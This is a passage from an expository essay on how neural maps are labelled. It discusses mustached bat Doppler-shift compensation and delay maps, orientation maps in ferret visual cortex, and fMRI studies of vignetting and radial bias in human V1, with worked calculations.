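The same arithmetic explains why the two clusters in the CF/CF area cover different ranges in kilohertz. A Doppler shift is proportional to the frequency it acts on, and the third harmonic is 1.5 times the frequency of the second, so the cluster that uses CF₃ covers a wider range than the cluster that uses CF₂. Converted to speed, both ranges run from about −2 to +9 metres per second. This agreement favours labelling the map in speed over labelling it in kilohertz, but it equally favours the ratio of echo frequency to call frequency, since each ratio corresponds to exactly one speed.

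The layout of the CF/CF area is weaker evidence that its neurons process Doppler shifts than the way those neurons respond. Each cluster has two frequency axes, one for the call and one for the echo, and the cochlea already orders both frequencies. When one frequency increases along the sheet and the other increases across it, every smooth function of the two, including speed, also changes in an orderly way. The responses are stronger evidence because the neurons need both tones to respond, and their response depends on how far the echo departs from an exact harmonic of the call.

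### The speed on the DSCF axis

A DSCF neuron's place on the frequency axis depends only on the echo. If the call stayed at 61 kHz, each echo frequency would correspond to one speed, as in the invented row. But in flight the mustached bat lowers its call to keep the echo's frequency steady, like the imagined bat whose row of neurons controlled its voice. This behaviour is called Doppler-shift compensation.

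In *Doppler-shift compensation by the mustached bat*, bats carried by a device over 12 metres at constant speeds compensated at every speed tested, from 0.1 to 5.0 metres per second. They usually lowered the call's frequency in small steps, averaging 93 Hz, and took about half a second and 11 calls to reach a steady level. Schoeppler, Schnitzler and Denzinger (2018) write in *Precise Doppler shift compensation in the hipposiderid bat, Hipposideros armiger* that bats compensate to keep echoes from straight ahead within the narrow band where their hearing is most specialised and they can detect the fluctuations in loudness and frequency caused by an insect's wingbeats. *Conjugating time and frequency* notes that the ear is also relatively insensitive to the bat's own CF₂, so the call doesn't drown out the echo.

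Suppose, then, that a bat flies straight at a wall at 4 metres per second in still air. If it kept calling at 61.0 kHz, the echo would return at

61.0 × (343 + 4) / (343 − 4) = 62.44 kHz,

just beyond the upper end of the DSCF map. To bring the echo back to 61.0 kHz, the bat has to lower its call to

61.0 × (343 − 4) / (343 + 4) = 59.59 kHz.

The difference between echo and call is now 1.41 kHz. The table repeats this calculation for other situations, always with the call set so that a wall straight ahead would return an echo at 61.0 kHz.

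| Situation | Call CF₂ (kHz) | Echo CF₂ (kHz) | Echo minus call (kHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat at rest, facing a wall | 61.00 | 61.00 | 0.00 |
| Bat at 2 m/s, wall ahead | 60.29 | 61.00 | 0.71 |
| Bat at 4 m/s, wall ahead | 59.59 | 61.00 | 1.41 |
| Bat at 2 m/s, insect ahead flying towards it at 1 m/s | 60.29 | 61.36 | 1.06 |
| Bat at 4 m/s, insect ahead flying towards it at 1 m/s | 59.59 | 61.36 | 1.76 |
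| Bat at 4 m/s, wall 30° to one side | 59.59 | 60.81 | 1.22 |

In the first three rows, the bat's speed rises from zero to 4 metres per second, but the peak of activity in the DSCF area stays at the site for 61.0 kHz. The position of the peak therefore doesn't indicate how fast the bat is approaching the wall. During the half-second that compensation takes, the bat flies about two metres at a constant 4 metres per second, but the peak moves because the frequency of the wall's echo falls from 62.44 kHz.

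A different speed does remain available. Let the bat fly at speed v, and let an insect straight ahead fly towards it at speed u. The insect's echo returns at

f = f₀ · (c + v)/(c − v) · (c + u)/(c − u),

where f₀ is the call. A compensating bat has chosen f₀ so that the first two factors multiply to a reference frequency, f_ref, which here is 61.0 kHz. That leaves

f = f_ref · (c + u)/(c − u).

The echo's frequency no longer depends on the bat's own speed. In two rows of the table, an insect approaching at 1 metre per second returns an echo at 61.36 kHz, whether the bat flies at 2 or 4 metres per second. So the DSCF axis could represent the speed of prey relative to the background. If so, its range of 60.6 to 62.3 kHz covers insects retreating at up to 1.1 metres per second and approaching at up to 3.6.

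An older study of horseshoe bats, which also compensate for Doppler shifts, makes this reading plausible. *Response of the Doppler echolocation system in the bat, Rhinolophus ferrumequinum* reports that these bats restore their echoes to about 83 kHz and can detect a change of 0.1 metres per second in the speed of a simulated target. At 83 kHz, that is a shift of less than 50 Hz. The study presumes that this sensitivity helps the bats pick out moving prey from the background.

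This reading assumes that compensation is complete and that the target is straight ahead. The wall in the last row of the table is stationary and 30° to one side, yet its echo, at 60.81 kHz, falls at the same place on the axis as the echo from an insect straight ahead retreating at about half a metre per second. The bat would need to know the direction of the echo to tell them apart. If wingbeats are what matters, as Schoeppler and colleagues propose, the useful signal may be how the echo's frequency fluctuates, and the place on the axis may matter mainly because hearing is sharpest there.

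Suga labels the DSCF axis "velocity" and gives its resolution as 5.6 centimetres per second per neuron. This figure is a 20 Hz step in echo frequency, converted to speed at 2.8 metres per second per kilohertz. The conversion is correct for a perched bat calling at 61 kHz, or for prey in front of a bat that is compensating, but wrong for a bat flying at a wall. Suga describes compensation in the same article, but the label doesn't specify which speed is meant.

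"Echo frequency" is a safer description, but it also needs qualifying. *Conjugating time and frequency* gives the band of heightened sensitivity as 60 to 63 kHz in one subspecies of mustached bat and 57.5 to 60 kHz in another, so an echo at 60 kHz lies at the bottom of one band and the top of the other. The call also differs between males and females, and Suga notes that the organisation of the auditory system can differ between individuals along with their calls. Both bands have the same relation to the bat's own call, which suggests that the axis is better described as echo frequency relative to the bat's reference frequency.

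Suga interprets the axis for echo loudness as the angle that the target subtends, because a target that fills more of the sound beam reflects more of it. But an echo also gets louder when the bat calls louder. The label "subtended angle" therefore depends on the assumption that the brain corrects for the loudness of the call, just as "velocity" depends on an assumption about the call's pitch.

In the worked example, the CF/CF area tracks closing speed better than the DSCF area does. Its neurons compare call and echo, so the peak of activity should move as the frequency difference grows from zero to 1.41 kHz. If the bat compensates perfectly, however, the frequency of the wall's echo stays constant and the frequency of the call varies with closing speed. Someone who recorded only during such flights could mistake a neuron that responds to the call's frequency for one that measures speed. Suga's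 experiments with played sounds provide evidence that CF/CF neurons don't just track the call's frequency, since they respond poorly to the call's tone alone.

They do not settle whether each neuron is tuned to a closing speed or to one particular pair of frequencies. A neuron tuned to a closing speed of 4 metres per second should respond equally when a call at 59.59 kHz returns at 61.00 kHz and when a call at 61.00 kHz returns at 62.44 kHz. A neuron tuned to one pair of frequencies would respond to only one of these. Suga writes both that each column in the area has its own combination of two frequencies and that the neurons are specialised for a particular relationship between the tones. If the first description is more exact, 4 metres per second would correspond to a band of neurons running diagonally across the map rather than to any single neuron.

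### Neurons with more than one label

These arguments depend on the recordings having found the right variables for each area, and later recordings added more variables. Researchers had thought that DSCF neurons respond mainly to single frequencies, as neurons in the primary auditory cortex of other mammals do. Fitzpatrick, Kanwal and colleagues (1993) found in *Combination-sensitive neurons in the primary auditory cortex of the mustached bat* that these neurons respond more strongly to combinations, in particular the FM₁ sweep of the call followed by the CF₂ tone of the echo. The response also depended on the delay between the two.

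The frequency and loudness axes of the DSCF area therefore still describe where neurons lie, but they do not fully describe what makes the neurons fire. Two insects whose echoes have the same frequency and loudness can evoke different responses if one is nearer. The need for a call sweep also suggests that the neurons are most active when the bat is listening for its own echoes, so a label that refers to echolocation fits them better than a general one such as "sounds near 61 kHz".

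Social calls complicate that too. Washington and Kanwal (2008), in *DSCF Neurons Within the Primary Auditory Cortex of the Mustached Bat*, describe DSCF neurons as multifunctional because they respond to communication sounds as well as echoes. In *Syntax processing by auditory cortical neurons*, Esser, Condon and colleagues recorded from neurons in the FM-FM area while playing natural social calls and versions with disrupted timing, and found responses there as well. Suga, a co-author of that study, had supposed in 1989 that other parts of the cortex probably handled communication.

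A neuron tuned to an echo delay of 6 milliseconds, which corresponds to an object about a metre away, can also fire during another bat's social call, when there may be no object at that distance. It seems more likely that what the firing represents depends on what the bat is doing than that the neuron misrepresents the call as an echo. On this view, the cells that receive the neuron's output also receive a signal indicating whether the bat has just called. The recordings can't decide between these interpretations, since they show only that the neuron fires both to echoes and to social calls.

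Different variables can also share one axis of a map. Greiter and Firzlaff (2017), in *Representation of three-dimensional space in the auditory cortex of the echolocating bat P. discolor*, recorded from 95 sites in three anaesthetised bats. At 67 of them, a call and echo together evoked a response at least 30% stronger than the sum of the responses to each alone. The preferred delay between call and echo at these sites ranged from 2.6 to 17.0 milliseconds and lengthened from the front of the area to the back, with a rank correlation of 0.78. This correlation is strong for a neural map, but position still leaves about 39% of the variation in the ranks unexplained (1 − 0.78²), so neighbouring sites often prefer different delays.

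Greiter and Firzlaff then simulated echoes from many directions, including the effects of the bat's sound beam, its outer ears and the loss of sound in air. Preferred elevation was ordered along the same front-to-back axis. Neurons at the front, which prefer short delays, tended to prefer targets below the horizon. In Yarrow and colleagues' pallid bats, preferred frequency mostly did not predict preferred direction, but here preferred delay and preferred elevation change together along the axis. Position alone would therefore support calling the axis a map of height as readily as a map of distance.

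The neurons' tuning is better evidence than their positions for whether to label the map distance or elevation. Tuning to delay was sharp, but tuning to direction changed with the loudness of the echo, so a neuron's preferred region of space could widen or narrow without the target moving. Distance is therefore the more secure label, though this doesn't show that the order by elevation is accidental. Suga and colleagues had earlier found that such neurons in the mustached bat responded to a region about 70° wide even for faint sounds, and concluded that a separate population handled direction. However, their loudspeakers did not reproduce the shape of the bat's own sound beam, which helps make echoes from different directions differ.

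### Natural calls, real objects and the reading of the map

Most work on these maps used isolated pairs of artificial sounds, one standing in for the call and one for the echo. A hunting bat produces a stream of calls that speeds up as it nears its prey, sometimes to more than 200 a second. The review *Neural Processing of Naturalistic Echolocation Signals in Bats* (2022) describes the results Beetz and colleagues (2016) got when they used a stream of calls instead of isolated pairs.

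Several groups, including Hechavarría and colleagues (2013), had discussed a prediction that follows from the distance map. As a bat approaches a target, the echo delay shrinks, so activity should sweep across the cortex from neurons that prefer long delays to neurons that prefer short ones. Beetz and colleagues placed a row of electrodes along the map in anaesthetised fruit-eating bats and played them a recorded approach flight. The predicted wave appeared, travelling from the back of the area to the front. It disappeared when they played the same calls and echoes as separate pairs, in random order and at least half a second apart.

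They propose that suppression explains the difference. In a rapid stream, each sound dampens the response to the next, and a neuron partly recovers only near its preferred delay. With half a second of silence between pairs, the neurons have time to recover and respond to many delays. So the natural stream sharpens the map, and experiments with isolated pairs may understate how selective these neurons are when the bat is flying.

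A recorded approach also reintroduces a confound that isolated pairs avoid. During an approach, the delay shortens as the echoes grow louder and time passes, so a wave of activity that follows the delay also follows loudness and elapsed time. Distance is still the natural interpretation, because the neurons' preferences for delay were measured separately. A stricter test would play calls at the natural rate with the delays out of order and check whether the activity jumps to match each delay.

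Tests with natural sounds can support a map's label, but they can also show that it should be narrower. In real surroundings, a bat's call returns several echoes, for example from a branch and then from the tree behind it. Earlier experiments with a single call and several echoes had suggested that the cortex tracks several objects in parallel. *Cortical neurons of bats respond best to echoes from nearest targets* reports that responses to the later echoes are suppressed. In a natural stream of calls and echoes, "distance to the nearest object" therefore describes the map better than "distance to a target". The study points out that this default could help a fast-moving animal avoid an immediate obstacle, though the animal would lose information about what lies beyond it.

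Even these bats were listening to recordings. *Dynamic representation of 3D auditory space in the midbrain of the free-flying echolocating bat* reports what it calls the first delay-tuned responses to echoes from physical objects in flying bats, after nearly four decades of experiments that simulated distance. That removes one serious doubt, that delay tuning might be an artefact of loudspeakers and restraint, but only for the midbrain. Delay-tuned neurons in another midbrain structure, the inferior colliculus, have no orderly layout, so a bat's brain can encode echo delay without mapping it.

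Whether the bat uses the orderly layout in its cortex depends on how later stages read it, which Suga found puzzling. Neurons are tuned too broadly for a single distance or speed to activate only one spot. Suga estimated that a single value best excites a strip of about 2,500 neurons, while some 125,000 respond to some degree. If several echoes arrive together, the activity has several peaks. To read distance or speed from the location of the most active neurons, some mechanism would have to compare all these responses, and Suga could not say whether it would use the highest firing rate, the total number of spikes or something else. The cerebellum, which helps control movement, could use the layout, since both the CF/CF and FM-FM areas send signals towards it. Finding out whether it does requires interventions such as silencing an area with the drug muscimol.

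James Simmons, a neuroscientist at Brown University, doubts that bats convert calls and echoes entirely into a spatial display like a visual picture, as the word "map" suggests. In his view, the timing of the neural responses is preserved and directly affects what the bat perceives. A delay map represents the time between call and echo by the location of the active neurons, so on this view it could be at most part of how the bat perceives distance.

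The precision of bats' hearing lends some support to this doubt but does not prove it right. Bats can tell apart distances that differ by less than a centimetre, or about 60 microseconds of echo delay, whereas the preferred distance in the FM-FM area changes by about two centimetres from one neuron to the next. A bat that relied only on the most active neuron could not do so well. But broadly tuned neurons overlap, so a small change in distance alters the balance of activity among many of them. Suga allowed for this when he suggested that acuity depends on the width of the tuning curves and the number of neurons, as well as on the step between columns. The distance could be recovered from that balance to within a centimetre, which would require each neuron's preferred distance but not its position in the cortex.

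## Changing the stimuli: what orientation maps in visual cortex respond to

An experimenter can test whether a bat's neural map represents echo frequency or target speed by changing the bat's call so that the two no longer vary together. Researchers have run similar experiments on the orientation map in the primary visual cortex (V1), first in ferrets and later in human volunteers. They kept the orientation of the lines on the screen fixed and changed another feature of the image, and the map still changed.

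### How gratings produce an orientation map

Researchers usually measure an orientation map by filming the exposed surface of the brain while the animal faces a screen. Active tissue draws more blood, which slightly changes the light the tissue reflects. *Axon topography of layer 6 spiny cells to orientation map*, a study of cats, describes a typical set-up. A camera focused 0.7 millimetres below the surface recorded the cortex under orange light while the screen showed gratings, which are patterns of parallel light and dark stripes. The gratings filled the screen, appeared at eight evenly spaced orientations, and drifted back and forth at right angles to their stripes.

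Each pixel of the film then needs a preferred orientation. *Breaking cover*, a study of how visual cortex responds to camouflaged shapes, describes the classic method, which treats the responses as arrows and adds them up. If a pixel gives the response Rₖ to the orientation θₖ, its preferred orientation is

θ_pref = ½ · angle of Σₖ Rₖ (cos 2θₖ, sin 2θₖ).

The angles are doubled because a line at 180° is the same as a line at 0°. Suppose a pixel responds with 2 units to stripes at 0° and 45° and with 1 unit to stripes at 90° and 135°. The arrows add up to (1, 1), which points at 45°, and halving that angle gives a preferred orientation of 22.5°. The formula gives an answer for almost any pixel whose responses are unequal, whatever the cause.

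A drifting grating has few properties to vary. Its brightness is

B = cos 2π(ku − ft),

where u is distance measured at right angles to the stripes and t is time. The spatial frequency k is the number of stripe cycles per degree of visual angle, and the temporal frequency f is the number of cycles that pass a fixed point each second. Distance along the stripes doesn't appear in the formula, so sliding a grating along its own stripes changes nothing on the screen. Vertical stripes can visibly drift left or right, but not up or down.

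In a grating experiment, the axis of motion is always at 90° to the orientation, so a map of preferred orientation also shows the preferred axis of motion. Before 2003, most researchers nonetheless thought of V1 as a set of overlapping maps for orientation, direction of motion and spatial frequency. On this view, researchers could predict which neurons a given combination of features would activate by finding where the maps intersect.

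### Short bars in ferrets

Basole, White and Fitzpatrick (2003), in *Mapping multiple features in the population response of visual cortex*, tested this view by showing ferrets a field of short bars that all had the same orientation. Because a short bar has visible ends, it can be seen moving in any direction, including along its own length. This let the experimenters vary the bars' orientation, length, direction and speed independently. They filmed the cortex by optical imaging and, according to Duke Health's *Rethinking How the Brain Sees Visual Features* (2003), also recorded from individual neurons to confirm that the images reflected neural activity.

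Changing the direction or speed of the bars, while keeping their orientation the same, changed which patches of cortex were active. David Fitzpatrick, one of the experimenters, said that the activity shifted much more than they had expected. If the map represented only bar orientation, it should have shifted little. The shifted patterns also looked identical to patterns produced by bars with a different orientation, length, direction and speed, so nobody could have worked out the bars' orientation from the pattern of activity alone.

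Fitzpatrick stressed that the neurons still responded to the textures with remarkable selectivity, but for a narrow band of spatial and temporal information that many combinations of features can produce. Basole and colleagues concluded that activity in V1 is better described as "a single map of spatiotemporal energy" than as the intersection of several maps.

### Spatiotemporal energy: a short bar moving obliquely

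Any moving image is a sum of drifting gratings with different orientations, spatial frequencies and temporal frequencies. The image's spatiotemporal energy is the strength of each of these component gratings. A full-screen grating has only one component, so the pattern and its energy have the same orientation, but for a short bar the two orientations can differ.

Take an invented example, a thin vertical bar 1° long that moves up and to the right, at 45° to its own length. Consider only neurons that prefer a spatial frequency of 0.5 cycles per degree. Let τ be the tilt of a component grating from vertical, with clockwise tilts positive. The strength of each component, relative to the vertical one, is

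S(τ) = [sin(πLk sin τ) / (πLk sin τ)]²,

where L is the length of the bar. A long bar contains little besides nearly vertical components. A short one contains tilted components too, because of its ends.

All the components travel with the bar, but they don't pass a fixed point equally fast. If the bar moves at speed s, the temporal frequency of each component is

f(τ) = ks · |cos(τ + 45°)|.

Components tilted 45° clockwise lie along the bar's path, so they slide along their own stripes and produce no flicker at all. Components tilted 45° anticlockwise lie square across the path and flicker fastest. Suppose finally that the neurons respond best to a temporal frequency of 3 Hz and less to slower or faster flicker, according to

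T(f) = (f/3) · e^(1 − f/3).

The response of the neurons that prefer tilt τ is then roughly S(τ) × T(f). The table gives this response for a bar moving at 4° and at 20° per second.

| Tilt preferred by the neurons | Strength of component | Flicker at 4°/s (Hz) | Response at 4°/s | Flicker at 20°/s (Hz) | Response at 20°/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −45° | 0.65 | 2.00 | 0.61 | 10.00 | 0.21 |
| −30° | 0.81 | 1.93 | 0.75 | 9.66 | 0.28 |
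| −15° | 0.95 | 1.73 | 0.83 | 8.66 | 0.41 |
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.80 | 7.07 | 0.61 |
| 15° | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 5.00 | 0.81 |
| 30° | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 2.59 | 0.80 |
| 45° | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 60° | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 2.59 | 0.51 |

The bar is vertical at both speeds, but the slow bar most strongly activates neurons that prefer a tilt of about −11°, and the fast bar most strongly activates those that prefer about +23°, a shift of 34°. A full-screen grating tilted 23° clockwise and drifting at 7.5° per second would also excite the neurons at the second peak, because it supplies them with the same spatial and temporal frequency as the fast bar does. An observer who assumed that the map shows the orientation of lines would wrongly conclude that the bar was tilted in both cases.

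With a bar 4° long, the strength falls to 0.38 at a tilt of 15° and to zero at 30°, so even at 20° per second the peak stays within about 3° of vertical. This explains why long bars and gratings make the map look like a map of line orientation. The angles depend on the invented tuning, and real neurons respond to a range of tilts and frequencies, which would smooth the peaks. But slow movement should still favour neurons tuned to stripes across the path, and fast movement should favour those tuned to stripes closer to parallel with it.

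### One map or several

*Mapping of stimulus energy in primary visual cortex* (Mante and Carandini, 2005) showed that the ferret results, which had surprised the experimenters, follow from what was already known about V1 neurons. In the paper's model, each neuron adds up the stimulus energy in one region of a three-dimensional space, with two axes for spatial frequency (horizontal and vertical) and one for temporal frequency. Together, the neurons' regions cover every orientation and a plausible range of frequencies. The model correctly predicted how the activity changes with the length, direction and speed of the bars. It also explains why fast-moving dots seem to leave streaks along their paths.

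On this account, the neurons responded to energy at a particular orientation rather than to the orientation of bars as such. Experiments with gratings could not separate the two. The old map is still useful for predicting responses to gratings, but it needs a narrower label.

Baker and Issa (2005), in *Cortical Maps of Separable Tuning Properties Predict Population Responses*, agreed that maps of orientation and spatial frequency were not enough to describe the ferret data. Their remedy was to add a map of temporal frequency tuning and keep the maps separate. "Separable" means that a neuron's response is a product of three independent factors,

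R = O(θ) · S(k) · T(f),

for orientation, spatial frequency and temporal frequency. They found that three such maps suffice to describe the measured activity.

Much of this disagreement is about labels. Orientation, spatial frequency and temporal frequency are the three coordinates of the space in which Mante and Carandini placed their neurons, so "one map of energy" and "three maps of its coordinates" can describe the same cortex. In both accounts, the location of the activity depends on how a bar moves as well as on its tilt.

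They do differ if the tuning isn't separable. A separable neuron that prefers 3 Hz prefers it at every spatial frequency. Its preferred speed, f/k, is therefore 6° per second for stripes at 0.5 cycles per degree and 3° per second for stripes at 1 cycle per degree. A neuron tuned to speed would prefer 6° per second for both, so its preferred temporal frequency would double from 3 Hz to 6 Hz for the finer stripes.

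*Functional architecture for speed tuning in primary visual cortex of carnivores* (2025) reports clusters of speed-tuned neurons in ferret V1. A reanalysis of older imaging data from cats viewing gratings of varied spatial and temporal frequency found patches of speed tuning in three animals, mostly for slow speeds of 2 to 10° per second. Three independent maps can't exactly describe those patches. An energy model can include them because it allows a neuron to collect energy from a slanted region in which temporal frequency rises with spatial frequency. This flexibility is also a weakness, because a "map of energy" could fit almost any tuning until someone specifies the regions.

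### Reading orientation from human brain scans

Researchers can rarely film exposed human cortex, so they mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Gardner and Merriam (2021), in *Population Models, Not Analyses, of Human Neuroscience Measurements*, estimate that a voxel 2.5 millimetres across contains about 750,000 neurons. It also samples about 25 orientation columns, patches of neurons that share a preferred orientation. Since the columns in a voxel cover all orientations, their preferences should nearly cancel out.

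In 2005, however, two research groups used decoders to read the orientation of a grating from fMRI activity in V1, as de Lange and Ekman recount in *Vision*. The favoured explanation was that each voxel contains slightly more columns for some orientations than for others, and that a decoder could combine these small imbalances across many voxels. If this were right, researchers could have studied columns anywhere in the brain without a scanner fine enough to see them.

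In *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns*, Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues (2011) found a simpler source for the signal. Three volunteers in a scanner viewed a grating inside a ring 4.5° to 9.5° from the centre of gaze. The grating stepped through 16 orientations every 24 seconds, and the timing of each voxel's response within this cycle gave its preferred orientation. In a separate session, the researchers rotated a pair of opposite wedges around the centre of gaze to find which part of the visual field each voxel responded to.

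The map of preferred orientation matched the map of angular position. Voxels generally preferred stripes pointing towards the centre of gaze, a pattern known as a radial bias. Those that responded to places directly above or below the centre of gaze preferred vertical stripes, and those that responded to places on either side preferred horizontal ones. The correlation between preferred orientation and angular position was 0.52 over all voxels and 0.78 for the half with the clearest signals. This coarse map spans all of V1, whereas orientation columns repeat every millimetre or two.

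Freeman and colleagues first tested whether the decoder relied on the coarse map by averaging voxels with similar angular positions into a small number of groups. This averaging should remove random imbalances among columns but preserve the coarse map. Decoding stayed well above chance, but it fell to chance when they grouped the voxels at random.

They then did the reverse and removed the coarse map. For each voxel, let y be its response over time to the changing orientations, and let x be a sine wave with the timing expected from its angular position alone. What remains after removing x is

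r = y − [(y · x) / (x · x)] x.

Before removal, the decoder identified the correct orientation out of 16 in 54% of cases, against about 6% expected by chance. After removal, its accuracy fell to 20%. Removing sine waves with random timing reduced accuracy only to 43%, so the loss was not just a side effect of the procedure. The remaining 20% was within the range Freeman and colleagues expected from errors in matching the two maps. A large contribution from columns is therefore unlikely, but with three volunteers and noisy measurements, a small one could have been missed.

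A decoder's success had thus shown that orientation could be recovered from V1, but not what made this possible. Freeman and colleagues interpreted the coarse map as a real preference of the neurons, perhaps partly inherited from the retina. To test whether the visible edge of the ring might have created the map, they blurred both edges over 5°, more than twice the width of a stripe cycle. The map remained, with a correlation of 0.36. They attributed the lower correlation to the weaker signal.

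### How the frame can imitate orientation tuning

Thomas Carlson showed with a simulation in 2014 that the edge could produce the radial bias after all. Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018) developed and tested his idea in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*. They call the effect vignetting, after the vignette, or frame, around a picture. It arises wherever the contrast of a grating changes, so blurring the edge only spreads the effect over a larger area.

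Roth, Heeger and Merriam modeled V1 as a bank of filters, each tuned to one orientation and one range of spatial frequencies at one place in the image. The filters come in pairs whose stripes are offset by a quarter of a cycle, and the sum of a pair's squared outputs is the energy at that place. To simulate a voxel, they added the energy over all six orientation channels. The simulated voxels showed a radial bias in response to the ring-shaped gratings of the 2011 experiment, even though the total should have had no preferred orientation.

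*Shared computational principles for mouse superior colliculus and primate population orientation selectivity* (Kuo, Gardner and Merriam, 2025) explains the effect in terms of spatial frequency. A full-screen grating has a single spatial frequency, but an edge spreads the grating's energy to other frequencies, in the direction perpendicular to the edge. At the top of a ring the edge is horizontal, so the spread is vertical.

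Suppose that the grating has 0.5 cycles per degree and that the edge shifts some of its energy by 0.2 cycles per degree. Vertical stripes vary only horizontally, so they start with a horizontal frequency of 0.5 and a vertical frequency of 0. The shift adds a vertical frequency of 0.2, and the overall spatial frequency becomes

√(0.5² + 0.2²) = 0.54 cycles per degree.

Horizontal stripes already vary vertically, so the same shift changes their frequency to 0.3 or 0.7 cycles per degree. A neuron that responds to frequencies between 0.4 and 0.6, at any orientation, would pick up the shifted energy from the vertical stripes but not from the horizontal ones. It would therefore seem to prefer vertical stripes at the top of the ring and, by the same reasoning, horizontal stripes at the side, where the edge is vertical. Both apparent preferences are radial, though the neuron is tuned only to spatial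 frequency.

If this explanation is right, changing the frame should change the map. Roth, Heeger and Merriam multiplied a grating by one of two fixed patterns that varied its contrast, either rings around the centre of gaze or wedges like slices of a pie. Directly above the centre of gaze, the edges of the rings are horizontal and those of the wedges are nearly vertical. The model therefore predicted the usual radial bias with rings, and a bias rotated by 90° with wedges.

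They tested 13 volunteers, some in a standard scanner and some in a more powerful one. The grating's orientation cycled as before while the frame stayed still throughout each run, so any response that followed the cycle had to come from the grating's orientation or its interaction with the frame. Voxels that preferred radial stripes when the frame had rings preferred stripes perpendicular to those when it had wedges. Patterns whose contrast varied smoothly had the same effect as patterns with sharp edges.

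A decoder trained and tested with the same frame could identify the orientation of the grating. When Roth, Heeger and Merriam trained it with one frame and tested it with the other, its accuracy fell significantly below chance, so it was making systematic errors rather than guessing. After they shifted the orientation labels for one frame by 90°, accuracy recovered almost to its original level. The decoder had learned a pattern that depended on both the grating and the frame, and this pattern was enough to identify the grating's orientation as long as the frame stayed the same.

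The match for individual voxels was weaker. Predicted and measured preferences correlated at 0.26 for rings and 0.20 for wedges. De Lange and Ekman call these correlations "arguably modest" and think other sources of orientation information may also contribute. Roth, Heeger and Merriam point out that noise in locating each voxel's part of the visual field would lower these figures. The decoder's reversal is better evidence for vignetting than the correlations, because few other explanations would predict a shift of exactly 90°.

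Roth, Heeger and Merriam also looked for a signal from orientation columns by shrinking the voxels from 2 to 0.9 millimetres. A smaller voxel contains fewer columns, so their preferences should cancel less, whereas the effect of the frame should stay the same. The smaller voxels showed no sign of columns. The researchers accept that human V1 has orientation columns but doubt that fMRI detects them at these resolutions.

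Vignetting can also affect recordings made with finer methods. Roth, Heeger and Merriam discuss an experiment that found orientation tuning in nerve endings that carry visual signals in mice. Its gratings filled a screen 75° wide, but mouse neurons respond to large areas of the visual field, and many of those recorded may have responded to an area that included the edge of the screen. Part of the reported tuning may therefore have come from vignetting.

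Other decoding findings are unaffected. For example, one of the 2005 studies showed that attending to one of two overlapping orientations changes activity in V1 enough for a decoder to tell which one it is. This holds whether the decoder uses columns, a coarse map or the effects of a frame.

### Holding the named variable fixed

The ferret and human experiments use the same test. Let x be the variable in a map's label, such as orientation, and let z be another property of the stimulus that varies with x in the usual experiment. The test is to hold x fixed, change z, and compare the activity M(x, z₁) with M(x, z₂). If the two are the same, z was not responsible for the map. If they differ, the label is wrong or incomplete. Basole and colleagues also found that two stimuli with different values of x can produce the same activity, so the activity alone doesn't identify x.

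How much the test shows depends on the choice of z. Freeman and colleagues held orientation fixed and changed the sharpness of the ring's edge, and the map stayed the same. But what mattered was the direction in which the contrast changed, which was the same for sharp and blurred rings, so the edge could still explain the map even though the result had seemed to rule it out. An unchanged map is therefore weak evidence for its label unless a rival theory predicts that the change in the stimulus would alter the map.

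A specific prediction also makes a positive result more informative, because almost any change to an image might disturb a map a little, for example by weakening the signal. The vignetting model predicted that the map would turn by 90°, and the energy model predicted how the activity would depend on the length, direction and speed of the bars.

Even when the test is clearly failed, the result applies only to the activity that was measured. An fMRI voxel pools hundreds of thousands of neurons, so its apparent preference can change with the frame while many of the neurons inside it keep theirs. Gardner and Merriam also warn of the opposite error, because a population can show orientation preferences in a scan when none of its neurons is tuned to orientation.

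### Natural scenes and the mouse midbrain

Several groups doubted that vignetting, or even the radial bias, explained everything that decoders could read from V1. Wardle, Ritchie and colleagues (2017), in *Edge-Related Activity Is Not Necessary to Explain Orientation Decoding*, argued against explaining decoding by edges alone, even though Carlson was one of the researchers. Freeman, Heeger and Merriam (2013), in *Coarse-Scale Biases for Spirals and Orientation in Human Visual Cortex*, reported that a decoder can tell clockwise from anticlockwise spirals. Both kinds have the same amount of radial orientation, so a radial bias alone could not separate them. Alink, Krugliak and colleagues (2013), in *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps*, went further, arguing that decoding needs neither a map across the whole of V1 nor a stimulus with one orientation throughout.

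Roth, Kay and Merriam (2022), in *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, calculated the effect of vignetting and tested whether any orientation tuning was left over. Removing the frame would not have eliminated vignetting, because every picture has edges and contrast changes inside most pictures too. They used scans of eight people who had each viewed between 9,000 and 10,000 photographs of natural scenes over 30 to 40 sessions. Such photographs combine orientation, spatial frequency and changes of contrast in a great many ways.

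They fitted two models to each voxel. The constrained model had 8 parameters and gave equal weight to all orientations, so any orientation preference it showed had to come from vignetting. The full model had 57 parameters and could weight each orientation differently. If voxels had real orientation tuning, the full model should predict their responses to new photographs better.

On average, the full model explained almost the same share of the variance as the constrained model (3.11% against 3.10%), and by the median it explained slightly less (2.04% against 2.12%). Roth, Kay and Merriam attribute this to overfitting, in which a model with many parameters fits the noise in the data and then predicts new data badly. Consistent with this, the full model's advantage tended to be larger in voxels with better signal, although the correlation was only 0.24.

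The layout of the preferences is more persuasive than the averages. The preferred orientations changed smoothly across V1 and followed an approximately radial pattern, most closely for voxels that responded to places 2 to 4° from the centre of gaze. They should have been scattered at random over the cortex if the extra parameters had captured only noise, or if the preferences had come from random sampling of columns. A radial map also matched the pattern better than a map in which all voxels preferred vertical stripes, or one in which each voxel preferred whichever of vertical and horizontal was nearer.

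The coarse map that Freeman and colleagues described in 2011 seems to exist, but their gratings could not have established it, because vignetting would have produced a similar map whether or not the neurons had a radial bias. The new evidence depends on the constrained model describing vignetting well, since any error in it could appear as orientation tuning in the full model. The orientation preference is also small compared with the other influences on a voxel's response. The new evidence is still better than a decoder's score, because the analysis tested whether vignetting could explain the data before attributing anything to orientation tuning.

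Kuo and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the mouse superior colliculus, the mammalian counterpart of the barn owl's optic tectum. Another group had imaged the surface of the mouse colliculus and found an orientation map that changed with the frame's size and shape and the grating's spatial frequency. This suggested that the neurons might change their preferred orientation from one stimulus to the next. Kuo and colleagues asked whether neurons with fixed properties could produce the same maps.

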